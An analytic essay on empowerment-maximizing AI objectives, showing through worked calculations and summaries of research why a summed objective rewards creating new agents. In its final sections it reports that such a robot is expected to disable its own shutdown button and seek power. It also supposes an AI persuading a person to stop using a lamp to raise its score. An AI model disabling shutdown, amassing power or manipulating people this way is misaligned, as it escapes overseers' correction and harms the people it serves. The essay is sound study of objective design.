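# Why an AI that maximizes total empowerment would gain by creating new agents

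## What an empowerment-maximizing AI is and where new agents enter its score

An empowerment-maximizing AI picks actions that increase how much other agents, usually people, can influence what happens next. Researchers in robotics and AI safety have proposed it as an alternative to machines that guess what a person wants and act on the guess. The formula for empowerment gives a number for one agent in one situation, so an AI that serves many agents needs another rule to combine their numbers into one score. The simplest rule is to add them. The sum, called total empowerment, rises when agents gain control and also when there are more agents. An AI that maximizes it can therefore gain by creating new agents, such as software copies, simple programs, engineered organisms or additional humans, without benefiting the people already alive.

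### Control measured in bits

An agent that can reliably choose among $k$ distinct outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of empowerment. A person in a room with one lamp and one switch can choose between two outcomes, lamp on or lamp off, and so has one bit. Two lamps with a switch each allow four patterns, which is two bits, and three lamps allow eight, which is three bits.

Real switches stick and real actions misfire, so the general definition comes from information theory. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, a paper on robot assistants, write the empowerment of a state $s$ as

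$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A_T \mid s)} I(A_T; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(A_T; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A_T, s).$$

Here $A_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $S_T$ is the state of the world after those actions, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps measured. $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about something in bits. The difference $I$, called mutual information, is therefore how much knowing the agent's actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions, and engineers call it the capacity of the channel from actions to states.

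For the lamp, suppose the person chooses on and off equally often. Someone who doesn't see the choice has one bit of uncertainty about the lamp, and someone who does see it has none, so the mutual information is one bit. If the person chose "on" nine times in ten, the mutual information would be only 0.47 bits, but empowerment would still be one bit, because it is the maximum over all the ways the person could choose. Even someone who never touches the switch has one bit of empowerment. If the switch does the opposite of what the person intended one time in ten, empowerment drops to about 0.53 bits, and if somebody cuts the wire, it drops to zero. It can't go lower, because mutual information is never negative.

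An extra option raises empowerment only if it leads to a distinct outcome. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors, of which one is too small for the person to use and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the right two. Empowerment also depends on the horizon and on what counts as the outcome. The original definition uses only the final state, whereas *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the whole path of states and lets the agent react along the way. Over three steps, the single lamp gives one bit of empowerment under the first definition, because it ends up either on or off, and three bits under the second, because it has eight possible histories.

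### From a creature's own drive to a rule for assistants

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the empowerment measure in 2005 with living creatures in mind rather than assistants. They wanted a drive that could guide an individual without long experience or knowledge of the whole world. Jacob Cannell quotes their examples in his 2022 forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*: sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more mates to choose from, and money gives a person more options. An artificial agent with this drive increases its own empowerment. In small simulated worlds, such agents move to the middle of rooms, pick up keys and avoid predators.

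An empowerment-maximizing machine becomes an assistant when it computes empowerment for someone else. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Polani proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics with a set of empowerment quantities that can be stated without language. One is used to keep the human's empowerment high, according to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' summary, and another measures the human's control over the robot.

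An AI might maximize a person's empowerment instead of guessing their goal because the guess can be badly wrong. A robot that infers a person's goal from their behaviour needs a list of candidate goals and a model of how people act. If the true goal is missing from the list, the robot confidently helps with the wrong thing. Du and colleagues describe a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, but it would need to know that they want to go there. Or it could move the objects, which leaves the person free to walk down the hallway or stay put.

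Cannell extends the argument to machines more capable than people. Nearly every long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence, so an AI that increases these for people serves their goals without a detailed model of those goals. An AI that plans for its own power already needs models of itself and others, so on this view it takes only a small change of design to make it pursue other people's power instead. The argument is weakest in its focus on the long term. Commenters objected that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. One of them, JenniferRM, asked what it would do if, after centuries of good life, she chose to die and so brought her own empowerment to zero. Cannell granted that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want and that the short-term part needs a learned model of their values, hence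 the "almost" in his title. But he maintained that a fully aligned AI would prevent the suicide, so he counted the example in favour of empowerment. Readers who disagree with him about this are disagreeing with the objective itself, not with an approximation of it.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham replaced channel capacity, which contains no goals, with a measure based on them, because they think power is mostly the ability to attain goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) takes a wide family of possible goals and estimates how likely a person would be to achieve each one if they pursued it. It raises each probability to an exponent above one, so that reliable options weigh more, then adds up the results and takes the logarithm. Someone who can surely attain any one of $k$ goals gets $\log_2 k$ bits, as with the lamps. Because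 the estimate allows for human error, their robot stops adding options once the person starts picking wrongly too often, whereas a capacity-maximizing robot would offer as many as it could. Their robot also maximizes softly, choosing higher-scoring actions with higher probability instead of always taking the best one, in case the metric has missed something. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version of the metric from axioms. Both papers cover several people at once, with a formula that gives extra weight to those who have the least power.

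A construction by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows that a person can have high empowerment without being able to reach any of their goals. The person has four possible goals and three steps to act. Under one robot policy, the person's actions reach the goals. Under the other, they only flip seven toggles that have no bearing on any goal. The toggle policy gives the person 9 bits of empowerment and the useful one about 3.7, so a robot that maximizes channel capacity chooses the toggle policy. Influence over meaningless toggles can also make up the whole score of a new agent built to flip them.

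### What the experiments tested

Most of the evidence concerns one person and one assistant. Du and colleagues built a gridworld, a small simulated board of square cells, in which a person tries to reach a goal cell but is obstructed by blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant can move the blocks but does not know the goal. When the person was boxed in at the centre of the board, the empowerment-maximizing assistant got them out and to the goal in all of 100 trials. A goal-guessing assistant that treated every cell as a possible goal succeeded in half, mostly because it sometimes put a block on the true goal and then waited for evidence that the person could no longer give. When there were only two candidate goals, one of them correct, the goal-guessing assistant also succeeded every time and was faster, averaging 2.6 steps against 4.8.

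The same paper reports a test with human participants, which is rare in this literature. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft with three thrusters, alongside a software copilot that could override their controls but could not see the landing site. Adding an empowerment bonus to the copilot's training raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. The bonus used a proxy for empowerment, the spread of final positions over ten random simulated flights, which takes far less computation than channel capacity. Participants also rated their control over the lander higher with the bonus, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

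When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented it from landing. One of Cannell's commenters took this as evidence that human empowerment is unsafe to maximize. Cannell answered that the game is too short to show much, and that a pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would gain empowerment by landing. That is plausible, but it means the result depends heavily on the horizon. Work by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, which Cannell describes, showed a similar effect. Their assistant opened a door and stepped aside when its horizon was long enough, but with a short horizon it stood in the way because the passage ahead seemed to offer few options.

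*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) trains neural networks to estimate effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's current action and later states. The estimate is based on what the person actually does, not the best they could do. The method was tested only with simulated people. On harder versions of the block world, it beat the spread-of-outcomes bonus, an older stand-in for empowerment that did worse than an assistant acting at random. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the assistant worked with a simulated partner trained to imitate human play. It earned an average reward of 91, against 69 for random actions and 5 for the older bonus.

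In Heitzig and Potham's small experiment, a robot and one simulated human share a gridworld with a locked door between the human and a green cell. The human wants to reach the green cell, but the robot does not know this, and its score treats every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to walk to the key, pick it up, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The last step matters because a robot standing in the doorway would undo the benefit of opening the door. The result is weak evidence about large AI systems, and Heitzig and Potham present it as a proof of concept and call for trials with many agents and real human subjects. Their 2026 paper contains propositions about toy situations and leaves empirical work to a companion paper.

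Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximized one human's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of randomly generated environments. This result is a reason to count the bystander's empowerment in the score too, which raises the question of who else should be counted.

In the four main set-ups (the block world, the lander, the kitchen and the locked room), the assistant can shift blocks, fire thrusters, carry ingredients or fetch a key, but it cannot add an agent, and the number of agents stays fixed throughout each run. The results are therefore evidence about whether the objective leads the assistant to help a given person, but not about what it would do if it could create new agents.

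### Where a new agent enters

Write $L$ for the list of counted agents, those whose empowerment enters the score. Total empowerment is

$$S = \sum_{i \in L} \mathcal{E}_i .$$

Now let the AI take some action that may also create agents. The score changes by

$$\Delta S = \sum_{\text{existing } i} \Delta \mathcal{E}_i \; + \sum_{\text{new } j \in L} \mathcal{E}_j .$$

This split follows from the definition, but none of the papers above proposes the plain sum over an open list of agents as an objective. The first term is the action's effect on the empowerment of agents who already exist. The second is the newcomers' empowerment. Because empowerment is never negative, each newcomer adds to the score if it has any control at all and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

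The person with two lamps in the earlier example has two bits. An AI could give that person a third lamp and switch, for three bits in total. It could instead put the third lamp in an empty cellar and connect it to a small program that can turn it on or off, so that the person has two bits and the program has one. Or it could remove one of the person's switches and use the parts to run two such programs, each with its own lamp, which leaves the person and each program with one bit. All three actions give a total of three bits, though only the first helps anybody. Which one the AI would choose depends on the resources each takes and how often the AI can repeat it.

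An AI would still gain by creating new agents if its score treated everybody as one combined agent instead of adding up their separate empowerments. Myers and colleagues assume a single human, but remark that their objective can equally be read as maximizing the empowerment of all the agents outside the assistant. Cannell, asked how to handle many people, wondered whether one might treat them as a single coordinated agent, and said he was not sure. But when agents act on separate parts of the world, the capacity of their combined channel is the sum of their separate capacities, a standard fact of information theory. A cellar full of programs would therefore add as much to the combined agent's empowerment as it would to the sum.

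Which new agents add to the total depends on the version of the measure. A thermostat that always does the same thing at the same temperature gets a full bit under channel capacity, which covers every signal its output wire could carry. It gets zero under effective empowerment, which is based on actual behaviour, because its action is already predictable from the state of the room. A program that switches its heater at random gets more than zero on both. Cannell notes that the capacity version also credits people with power they can't use in practice. Some sequence of keystrokes that anyone could type right now would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and the formula counts that wealth as within reach although nobody could work out the sequence.

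The other condition is that the AI counts the newcomer among the agents whose empowerment it maximizes, and Cannell's essay leaves open who those agents are. Asked whether such an AI would also serve aliens, animals, the earth, the dead or fictional beings, he answers "maybe yes", depending on how broadly the AI recognizes agency. He also suggests defining agents as systems that keep a high capacity to influence future states. Under that definition, the same capacity determines both the score and who is counted in it, so an AI that builds a system with a lot of control also adds an agent to the total.

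If instead only humans count, the second term contains no machines, but the AI may still create many of them as tools. In the locked-room gridworld, if the robot could build a second robot to fetch the key sooner, the human would gain power earlier, which would raise the score. Cannell expects even a fully altruistic AI to begin by seeking power for itself, since it needs the means to empower others. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to protect its own existence, often by disabling a button that would destroy it, because a destroyed robot can no longer assist anyone. The same reasoning may make it worthwhile to build more robots.

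An AI that maximizes total empowerment might create agents as tools or because their own empowerment counts toward its score. The two kinds can look identical from outside, and a crowd of software copies might be either. The test is whether the AI would still have reason to create the agents if the score left out their own empowerment. If it would, they are tools, and the AI has no reason to make more once another would add nothing to anyone's control or would reduce it by getting in people's way. If it would not, the AI creates them for the empowerment they add, so it has reason to keep them running and give them control even if they are useless to people. A helper whose own empowerment also counts raises the score in both ways, so the AI would keep making such helpers after they stopped helping. Tools can be dangerous too. Heitzig and Potham list a growing inequality of power between humans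 and AI systems among the possible effects of their objective, which counts only humans.

Even a list limited to humans can grow, because people have children. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer options for where to travel on vacation, and that nobody wants an assistant that discourages families from having children for that reason. The parents' loss falls in the first term of the split above. An assistant that considers only the parents counts only that loss, while one that considers every human also adds the child's empowerment, which may outweigh the loss and lead it to encourage births instead. Cannell wrote that an AI that empowers a narrow set of specific humans "may seek to end reproduction", and that this tendency breaks down as the set widens. Neither he nor Myers and colleagues ask how strongly an AI would push for more births once the set is wide.

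Heitzig and Potham come closest to naming the general problem. Near the end of their 2025 paper, they write that in very large contexts, issues with population ethics (the branch of philosophy concerned with how many people there should be and who they are) and with who counts as human "might arise", as with any other approach to alignment. A year later, they write that such issues "are likely to" arise, and compare them to those in welfare theory. Both times they give the issues a single sentence, without analysis, and the equations in both papers start from a set of humans specified in advance.

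## Why a sum of empowerment can grow faster with more agents than with stronger ones

The three lamps gave a total of three bits whether one person had every switch or the AI had wired one lamp to a program in the cellar. The totals were equal because one person can set three switches independently, so each switch adds a full bit no matter who gets it or how many they already have. Many resources don't work this way. Someone with ten cars can drive only one at a time. When an agent picks a single item from a menu, each added item increases its empowerment by less than the one before, so a sum over agents rewards the AI for giving a new agent its own menu instead of lengthening an existing one.

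An agent's empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes it can reliably reach. An agent that can reach any of 1,048,576 outcomes has 20 bits, and to raise it to 21 bits, the AI has to find it another 1,048,576 outcomes. Creating a new agent that can choose between two outcomes also adds one bit to the total, and two outcomes are usually much easier to provide than a million.

The formula uses a logarithm so that one person's separate choices add up, not to compare people. Heitzig and Potham require that when a person plays two games that don't affect each other, their power in the pair equals the sum of their power in each. Somebody who can reach any of 8 outcomes in one game and any of 4 in the other can reach 32 combinations, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, 3 bits plus 2 bits. But the logarithm also flattens as options increase, so once a designer adds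 different people's bits together, a stranger's second option counts for far more than the millionth option of somebody who already has plenty, without anyone having argued that it should.

### Twelve rooms

The calculations from here through the discussion of upkeep apply the definition of total empowerment to simple cases and do not come from the empowerment papers.

The AI can give a twelve-room house to one tenant or divide the rooms equally among several tenants, who cannot share rooms. Each tenant's outcome is the room they end up in.

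| Tenants | Rooms each | Bits each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.58 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.58 | 6.34 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four tenants give the highest total. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers inside them, so the total is the logarithm of the number of ways the tenants can be arranged in the house. One tenant with all 12 rooms has 12 arrangements. Three tenants with four rooms each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, four with three rooms each have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and six with two rooms each have 64. Twelve tenants have only one, since each has a single room.

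If the house started with one tenant, that tenant goes from twelve rooms to three and loses 2 bits of empowerment. The three newcomers together add 4.75 bits, so the total rises, and an AI that maximizes the total would move them in.

For $n$ agents who divide $R$ options equally, the total is

$$S(n) = n \log_2 \frac{R}{n}.$$

One more agent adds its own $\log_2(R/n)$ bits to the total but slightly shrinks every other agent's share. When $n$ is large, the others together lose $1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44 bits, regardless of the size of the pool. Adding agents therefore raises the total as long as each has more than 1.44 bits, and the total peaks when each has $e$ options, about 2.72. Since options come in whole numbers, three each is best in practice, as in the house example.

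At the peak the total is about $0.53R$ bits, so it grows in proportion to the pool, whereas a single agent holding the whole pool has only $\log_2 R$ bits. With a million options, one agent has about 20 bits, while some 368,000 agents with 2.72 options each have about 531,000 bits in total. If the AI then doubles both the pool and the number of agents, the group's total rises by another 531,000 bits. Giving the doubled pool to a single agent would add only one bit to its 20.

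### What upkeep does to the calculation

A free agent is unrealistic, because a program needs a processor and a person needs food. Let each agent use up $c$ options' worth of resources just by existing, on top of the $y$ options it gets to choose among. A pool of $R$ then supports $R/(c+y)$ agents, and the total is

$$S = \frac{R}{c+y}\,\log_2 y, \qquad \text{which is largest when} \qquad y(\ln y - 1) = c.$$

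With $c = 0$ this gives $y = e$ again. The results for a pool of a million options are as follows.

| Upkeep per agent | Best options each | Bits each | Number of agents | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 368,000 | 531,000 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 3.1 | 53,600 | 167,000 |
| 100 | 37.9 | 5.2 | 7,250 | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 226 | 7.8 | 816 | 6,380 |

Upkeep makes the AI create fewer agents and give each of them more. If keeping an agent alive takes a lot of resources, giving it only three options is wasteful. But the effect on each agent's power is modest. A hundredfold rise in upkeep, from 10 to 1,000, raises the best level from 3.1 bits to 7.8. The total in the bottom row is still more than 300 times what one agent could have with the same resources, even though about 82% of the pool goes to upkeep at that point.

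A second agent can raise the total even when the pool is only slightly more than twice the upkeep. With an upkeep of 1,000 and a pool of 2,100, one agent has 1,100 options, or 10.1 bits. Two agents have only 50 options each, yet their total is 11.3 bits. The AI would therefore take away more than 95% of the first agent's options, mostly to cover the second agent's upkeep. How much upkeep real programs, organisms and children need is an empirical question, but the equation has a finite answer for every value of $c$. A high enough upkeep can limit a given pool to one agent, but if the pool is large enough, the total is still higher with more agents.

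### The same rule in the economics of population

Economists have long used an equivalent condition, with well-being in place of the bits in the calculation above. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in the nineteenth century that, on utilitarian principles, one should weigh the happiness of additional people against what everyone else loses by making room for them. The best population is then the one that maximizes the number of people times their average happiness. The economist James Meade developed the idea in 1955, and it is known as the Sidgwick-Meade rule. Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, quotes Sidgwick's passage and counts it among three errors that Sidgwick introduced within a few pages.

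In the simplest case, a fixed stock of resources is shared equally. Write $w(x)$ for the well-being of a person who consumes $x$, and $w'(x)$ for the extra well-being that a little more consumption would bring. The philosopher Greaves, in *Optimum population size*, gives the condition for the largest total as

$$w(x) = x\,w'(x).$$

The left side is what a new agent adds to the total, and the right side is what the other agents together lose by giving up $x$. Substituting $\log_2 x$ for $w(x)$ gives $\ln x = 1$, so each agent has $e$ options.

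Atkinson (2012), in *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality*, worked out this case for human beings. He took well-being to be the natural logarithm of consumption and put its zero at $1.25 a day, the United Nations' line for extreme poverty at the time. The best population was then the one at which everybody lives on $3.40 a day, about 2¾ times the zero level. World average consumption was more than seven times that, so on these assumptions the population was far below the best size. Atkinson was illustrating the method and went on to criticize its assumptions. He also pointed out that a lower zero would favour an even larger population.

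His last point applies directly to empowerment. Economists have to argue about where the zero of well-being lies, which is hard to settle. The zero of empowerment is fixed by definition, since an agent with one option has zero bits and any agent with two or more has a positive amount. Because an agent needs so few options to add to the total, the calculation settles on agents with about three.

Greaves also covers the case where people produce resources. A newcomer who adds $F'$ to the common stock reduces what is left for the others by only $x - F'$, so the condition becomes $w(x) = w'(x)\,(x - F')$. An agent with upkeep $c$ and no output is the case $F' = -c$, and if we replace well-being with bits, the condition becomes $y(\ln y - 1) = c$, the equation above. Output has the opposite effect to upkeep. If every new agent adds more than one option to the pool, no number of agents is best,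 and the total keeps rising with each one added. Greaves describes a similar result from a 1969 paper by the economist Partha Dasgupta, whose model gave unlimited exponential population growth when output grew in step with people and capital. She calls that model completely unrealistic for a finite planet. The objection also applies to software agents, which would eventually run short of energy or chips. That shortage would limit their number, but we can infer little from it about how weak each one would be.

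*Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) studies rules that choose a population for each possible amount of a single resource. Under the total rule, doubling the resource doubles the best number of people and leaves each person's share unchanged. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson consider this reasonable because they interpret the resource as the carrying capacity of an environment. The same result is alarming for an AI that is meant to empower people. If each person already had the share that maximizes the total, an AI following this rule would use all the energy from a newly discovered source to create new agents. If existing people started with more than that share, it would also take some of theirs.

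How far the existing population is from that point depends on how much a percentage increase in numbers is worth compared with an equal percentage increase in each agent's options. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) estimates a similar ratio for real countries, using welfare and consumption per person. Because extra consumption brings diminishing benefits, population growth has added nearly 3 times as much to total welfare as equal percentage growth in consumption per person, on average across countries since 1960. For total empowerment, the ratio is the natural logarithm of the number of options each agent has. It equals 1 at the optimum of 2.72 options and about 14 for an agent with 20 bits. If people have many options, total empowerment therefore gives much more weight to numbers than these welfare estimates do.

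All of this depends on how quickly the curve flattens. Dasgupta, in *Birth and Death*, notes that the stronger the aversion to risk and inequality in living standards, the lower the best standard of living. In the limit it sinks to the zero level, a version of what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves finds that for the curves economists usually consider plausible, the best consumption is between 1.5 and 2.25 times the zero level. For the logarithm it is slightly higher, at 2.72 times. Renstrom and Spataro explain that such results arise because, when returns diminish, N+1 people sharing a given resource have a higher total than N people do. With bits, adding agents stops raising the total once each has only $e$ options. With a curve such as the square root, which reaches zero only when consumption does, the total keeps rising with numbers. Conversely, Atkinson shows that a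 sharp enough kink in the curve can make any population, however small, the best one.

An economist who dislikes the answer can therefore question the curve, as Eric Maskin does in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*. He doubts the two usual reasons for drawing a flattening curve of well-being, that people dislike risk and that society dislikes inequality. Neither is obviously about how good a life is for the person living it. The designer of an empowerment-maximizing AI can't question the curve in this way, because the flattening is built into the unit. How resources turn into options is still an open question.

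### Two ceilings on one agent

Besides flattening out, one agent's empowerment eventually stops.

One limit on an agent's empowerment is the number of states the world can be in. If an agent's influence shows only in the final state, and there are $K$ distinguishable final states, the agent can't have more than $\log_2 K$ bits, however many actions it has. The sole tenant of the twelve-room house already has the maximum of 3.58 bits, so nothing the AI gives them inside the house, such as faster legs, will increase their empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure has the same limit in the setting where they compare it with empowerment, a single choice among $k$ outcomes.

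The agent's own actions set the other limit. An agent that chooses one of $|A|$ actions at each of $T$ steps can send at most $T\log_2|A|$ bits into the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state this limit for their whole-path version of the measure. They also note that when outcomes are deterministic, the measure equals the logarithm of the number of different paths the agent's actions can produce.

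A person who types five keys a second for an hour on a 100-key keyboard makes 18,000 keystrokes at 6.64 bits each, so their empowerment is at most about 120,000 bits. They can reach that limit with a blank text file, because each sequence of keys leaves a different history on the screen. If the AI connects the same keyboard to a bank account, a factory or a fleet of ships, the person can do far more that matters, but their empowerment stays at about 120,000 bits. Doubling the number of keys would add 18,000 bits, while adding a second typist with their own blank file would add about 120,000.

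The text file, like the toggles that have no bearing on any goal, shows a flaw in channel capacity as much as a reason to create agents. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure would reward the bank account if people's possible goals include things that money can buy. But human error limits that measure too. In their model, a person picks what they want from a menu with a reliability set by a number $\beta$, and the best menu has about $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ items, where $\zeta$ is the exponent that favours reliable options. If $\beta = 5$, a person with two items to choose from chooses correctly more than 99 times in 100. With $\zeta = 2$, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, the best menu then has about 147 items. The person picks the one they want only half the time, so their power is 5.2 bits, and any longer menu would reduce it. A sum could get more than 5.2 bits from single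 choices of this kind only with another chooser.

The designer normally fixes the horizon and the action set, so the AI can't change them to raise the ceiling on each agent's empowerment. It can create more agents, though, each with their own ceiling. Once every existing agent had reached their ceiling, the AI could increase total empowerment only by creating new ones.

### When bits grow in step with resources

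The case against this starts from a footnote by Heitzig and Potham. Discussing a robot that has to divide resources between two people, they remark that a person's power in bits might plausibly grow in proportion to their money, if they can pay others to make independent choices in their favour. Ten hired people with a switch each would then give their employer ten bits of power, and twenty would give twenty, as with the lamps.

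If an agent's empowerment grows in proportion to its resources, dividing those resources among more agents doesn't change the total. A million dollars buys the same number of switches whether one person or a thousand people hold it. Heitzig and Potham's robot would still choose an equal split between the two people, but only because its rule gives extra weight to the weaker one. If agents need any resources just to exist, the plain sum is larger with fewer agents. With 100 units of resources, if each agent uses 5 to exist and every remaining unit yields one bit, one agent has 95 bits, ten agents have 50 in total, and twenty have none.

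That replaces the incentive to create agents with a worse one. With ten people alive, the score would rise by 5 bits if one of them ceased to exist and the others got that person's resources. A plain sum doesn't prevent this, because losing a person lowers it only by that person's bits.

The footnote offers a suggestion without data, in a part of the paper presented as hypotheses without formal analysis. The proportion may not hold for long. Someone who pays others to carry out instructions still has to give those instructions using the same limited supply of keystrokes and words as everything else, so the action ceiling applies. If the hired people decide for themselves, their work adds nothing to the payer's channel capacity, since the payer's actions no longer determine what happens. It might add to the payer's empowerment under the goal-based measure, as long as the payer's goals are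 attained. But a person who is certain to attain whichever one of $k$ mutually exclusive goals they pursue must be able to act in at least $k$ distinguishable ways, which follows from a chain of inequalities between attainment and influence that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove.

The incentive to create agents also returns if bits grow even slightly less than in proportion to resources. Suppose bits grow as the 0.9th power of resources, so that doubling an agent's resources multiplies its bits by 1.87 instead of 2. By the same method as before, the best size for an agent, not counting its upkeep, is nine times its upkeep. The total can then be raised by moving resources from agents above that size to a new agent, or by merging agents below it. If bits grow as the square root of resources, the best size falls to exactly the upkeep, so half of all resources go to upkeep. A single agent gives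 the largest total for every pool size only if bits grow at least in proportion to resources.

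## How several agents can be credited with control over the same thing

The tenants in the twelve-room house could not share rooms, and each of the two typists had their own blank file. Nobody's choice affected anybody else's outcome, so adding up the bits counted each piece of control once. But people share control of many things, and when several agents act on the same thing, their empowerments can add up to far more control than exists. An AI that maximizes total empowerment could then raise the sum by adding agents who control nothing new.

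### One lamp with many switches

A staircase light often has a switch at each end, and flipping either one toggles the light. Suppose a lamp has $n$ such switches with one agent at each, and all the agents decide at the same moment whether to flip. The lamp ends up either on or off, so there is at most one bit of control over it, however many switches it has. The results for this lamp, here and below, are calculated from published formulas and do not appear in the papers.

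One agent's influence depends on what the others do, so the formula needs an assumption about them. If the others leave their switches alone, the agent's choice determines whether the lamp ends up on or off, and the agent has 1 bit. The same is true of every agent, so the sum is $n$ bits, which for a thousand switches means 1,000 bits of control over a lamp with two states. If the others instead flip at random half the time, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the agent does, and the agent has 0 bits. One agent flipping this way is enough to leave every other agent with 0 bits.

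Published methods differ on this assumption. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who study one human and one robot, average over the actions the robot's policy would take. The human therefore has the full bit if the robot never touches the second switch, and none if the robot flips it at random. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use both assumptions. They treat the other agents' actions as noise when scoring an agent's empowerment, but when that agent picks its next action, it predicts the next state as if the others did nothing. Shah, Polani and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no agent could raise its own score by changing how it acts. At an equilibrium of the two-switch lamp, at least one agent flips half the time, which leaves the other with no bits, so their total empowerment never exceeds 1 bit.

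### Why passive agents raise the sum

Between "never flips" and "flips half the time" lie agents who flip now and then. If each agent flips with probability $q$, the others together reverse a given agent's choice with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-2q)^{\,n-1}\right),$$

and the agent's empowerment is that of someone whose switch misfires at that rate. Each newcomer adds its own bits but makes everybody else's switch less reliable, so the sum rises to a peak and then falls.

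| How often each agent flips | Agents at the peak | Bits each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 1 time in 100 | about 23 | 0.32 | 7.4 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | about 230 | 0.31 | 72 |
| Never | no peak | 1 | no limit |

If each agent acts a tenth as often, about ten times as many agents can share control, and their total empowerment is about ten times as high. Adding an agent raises the total most if it could flip its switch but never does. It has a full bit of empowerment, because channel capacity depends on what an agent could do, and it doesn't reduce the others' empowerment. The AI can therefore wire another switch to a lamp that somebody already uses, instead of adding a lamp as it did in the cellar.

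The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose a woman shares her lamp with 999 programs that never touch their switches, and she flips hers half the time. She has 1 bit of empowerment and each program has none, because her flips make the lamp unpredictable for them. If the AI persuades her to stop using the lamp, all thousand agents have 1 bit and the sum goes from 1 to 1,000. Her empowerment stays at 1 bit, so the total doesn't reflect any loss to her.

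Effective empowerment, which depends on what agents actually do, gives a switch that nobody ever flips 0 bits. It also limits the sum if the agents act independently of one another. Write $A_i$ for agent $i$'s action, $R$ for the resulting state and $K$ for the number of possible states. Then

$$\sum_i I(A_i;R) \;\le\; I(A_1,\dots,A_n;R) \;\le\; \log_2 K .$$

If the agents act independently, the sum of the information each agent's actions carry about the outcome can't exceed the information that all their actions carry together, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states. Software copies that run the same code on the same input don't act independently, so this limit need not hold for them.

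The lamp is an extreme case, and sharing does not always put agents in conflict. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) sort shared environments by what happens when each agent selfishly maximizes its own empowerment. In some, one agent can gain only if another loses, in others all end up with high empowerment, and in still others they settle into intricate equilibria. They describe a grid world in which agents sense only how many others lie in each direction. An agent alone always senses the same thing, and an agent in a crowd can't move, so agents have the most empowerment at a moderate distance from each other. Up to a point, then, a newcomer in that world increases the others' empowerment. The forum post *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a proof that POWER, a related measure, is scarce in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always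 another's loss. For games in which all players receive the same payoff, the post reports only a partial result, that POWER is not scarce.

Shah and colleagues' simulations show both competition and deference. They joined two pendulums at the tips with an elastic tendon and let each agent turn its own hinge. When one agent was much stronger, it swung upright and held the weaker one down. When the two were about equally strong, both could get upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. In a simulated flock, 99 agents maximized the empowerment of a single leader. They lined up with one another and gave up their freedom of direction, and the leader moved against them. The 99 became predictable, much like agents that leave their switches alone, but they did so to raise one agent's empowerment rather than the total.

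The amount of double counting also depends on what counts as the outcome. If the state includes the position of every switch as well as the lamp, there are $2^n$ possible states and each agent fully controls one switch, so the sum of $n$ bits contains no double counting. But most of those bits only reflect control over which way the switches point, which is trivial in the same way as the typist's control over a blank text file. A designer who wants to exclude such trivial control has to specify which features of the world matter, and the more people share control of those features, the more double counting a plain sum contains.

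### Averaging over other people's goals

Heitzig and Potham use an axiom to set the assumption about other people. To estimate how well one person can attain a goal, their measure averages the others' behaviour over all the goals those others might have. Suppose the lamp starts off and everybody has two possible goals, lamp on and lamp off. Only those who want it on flip. Averaged over goals, each of the others flips half the time, so the lamp ends up on with probability ½ whatever the person does. The axiom therefore leads to the random-flip assumption.

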